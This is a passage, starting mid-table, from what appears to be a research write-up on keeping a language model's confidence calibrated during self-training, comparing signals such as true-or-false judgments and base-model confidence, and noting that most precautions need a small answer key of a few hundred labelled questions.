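| Its true-or-false judgments | Reduced on four models, not reliably on longer streams | It judges answers better than it states its confidence |
| Entropy of the calibrated starting model | Corrected most drift in either direction | Someone has calibrated it, and its accuracy won't change much |
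| Confidence of its base version | Reduced | The base version is well calibrated |

Training on each answer only once is the easiest of the precautions, and it needs no answer key. Most of the others need at least a small answer key, if only to check that the assumption holds. Calibrating the starting model in the five-round experiment took 300 questions with known answers, while Damani and colleagues used 20,000 to train directly on outcomes.
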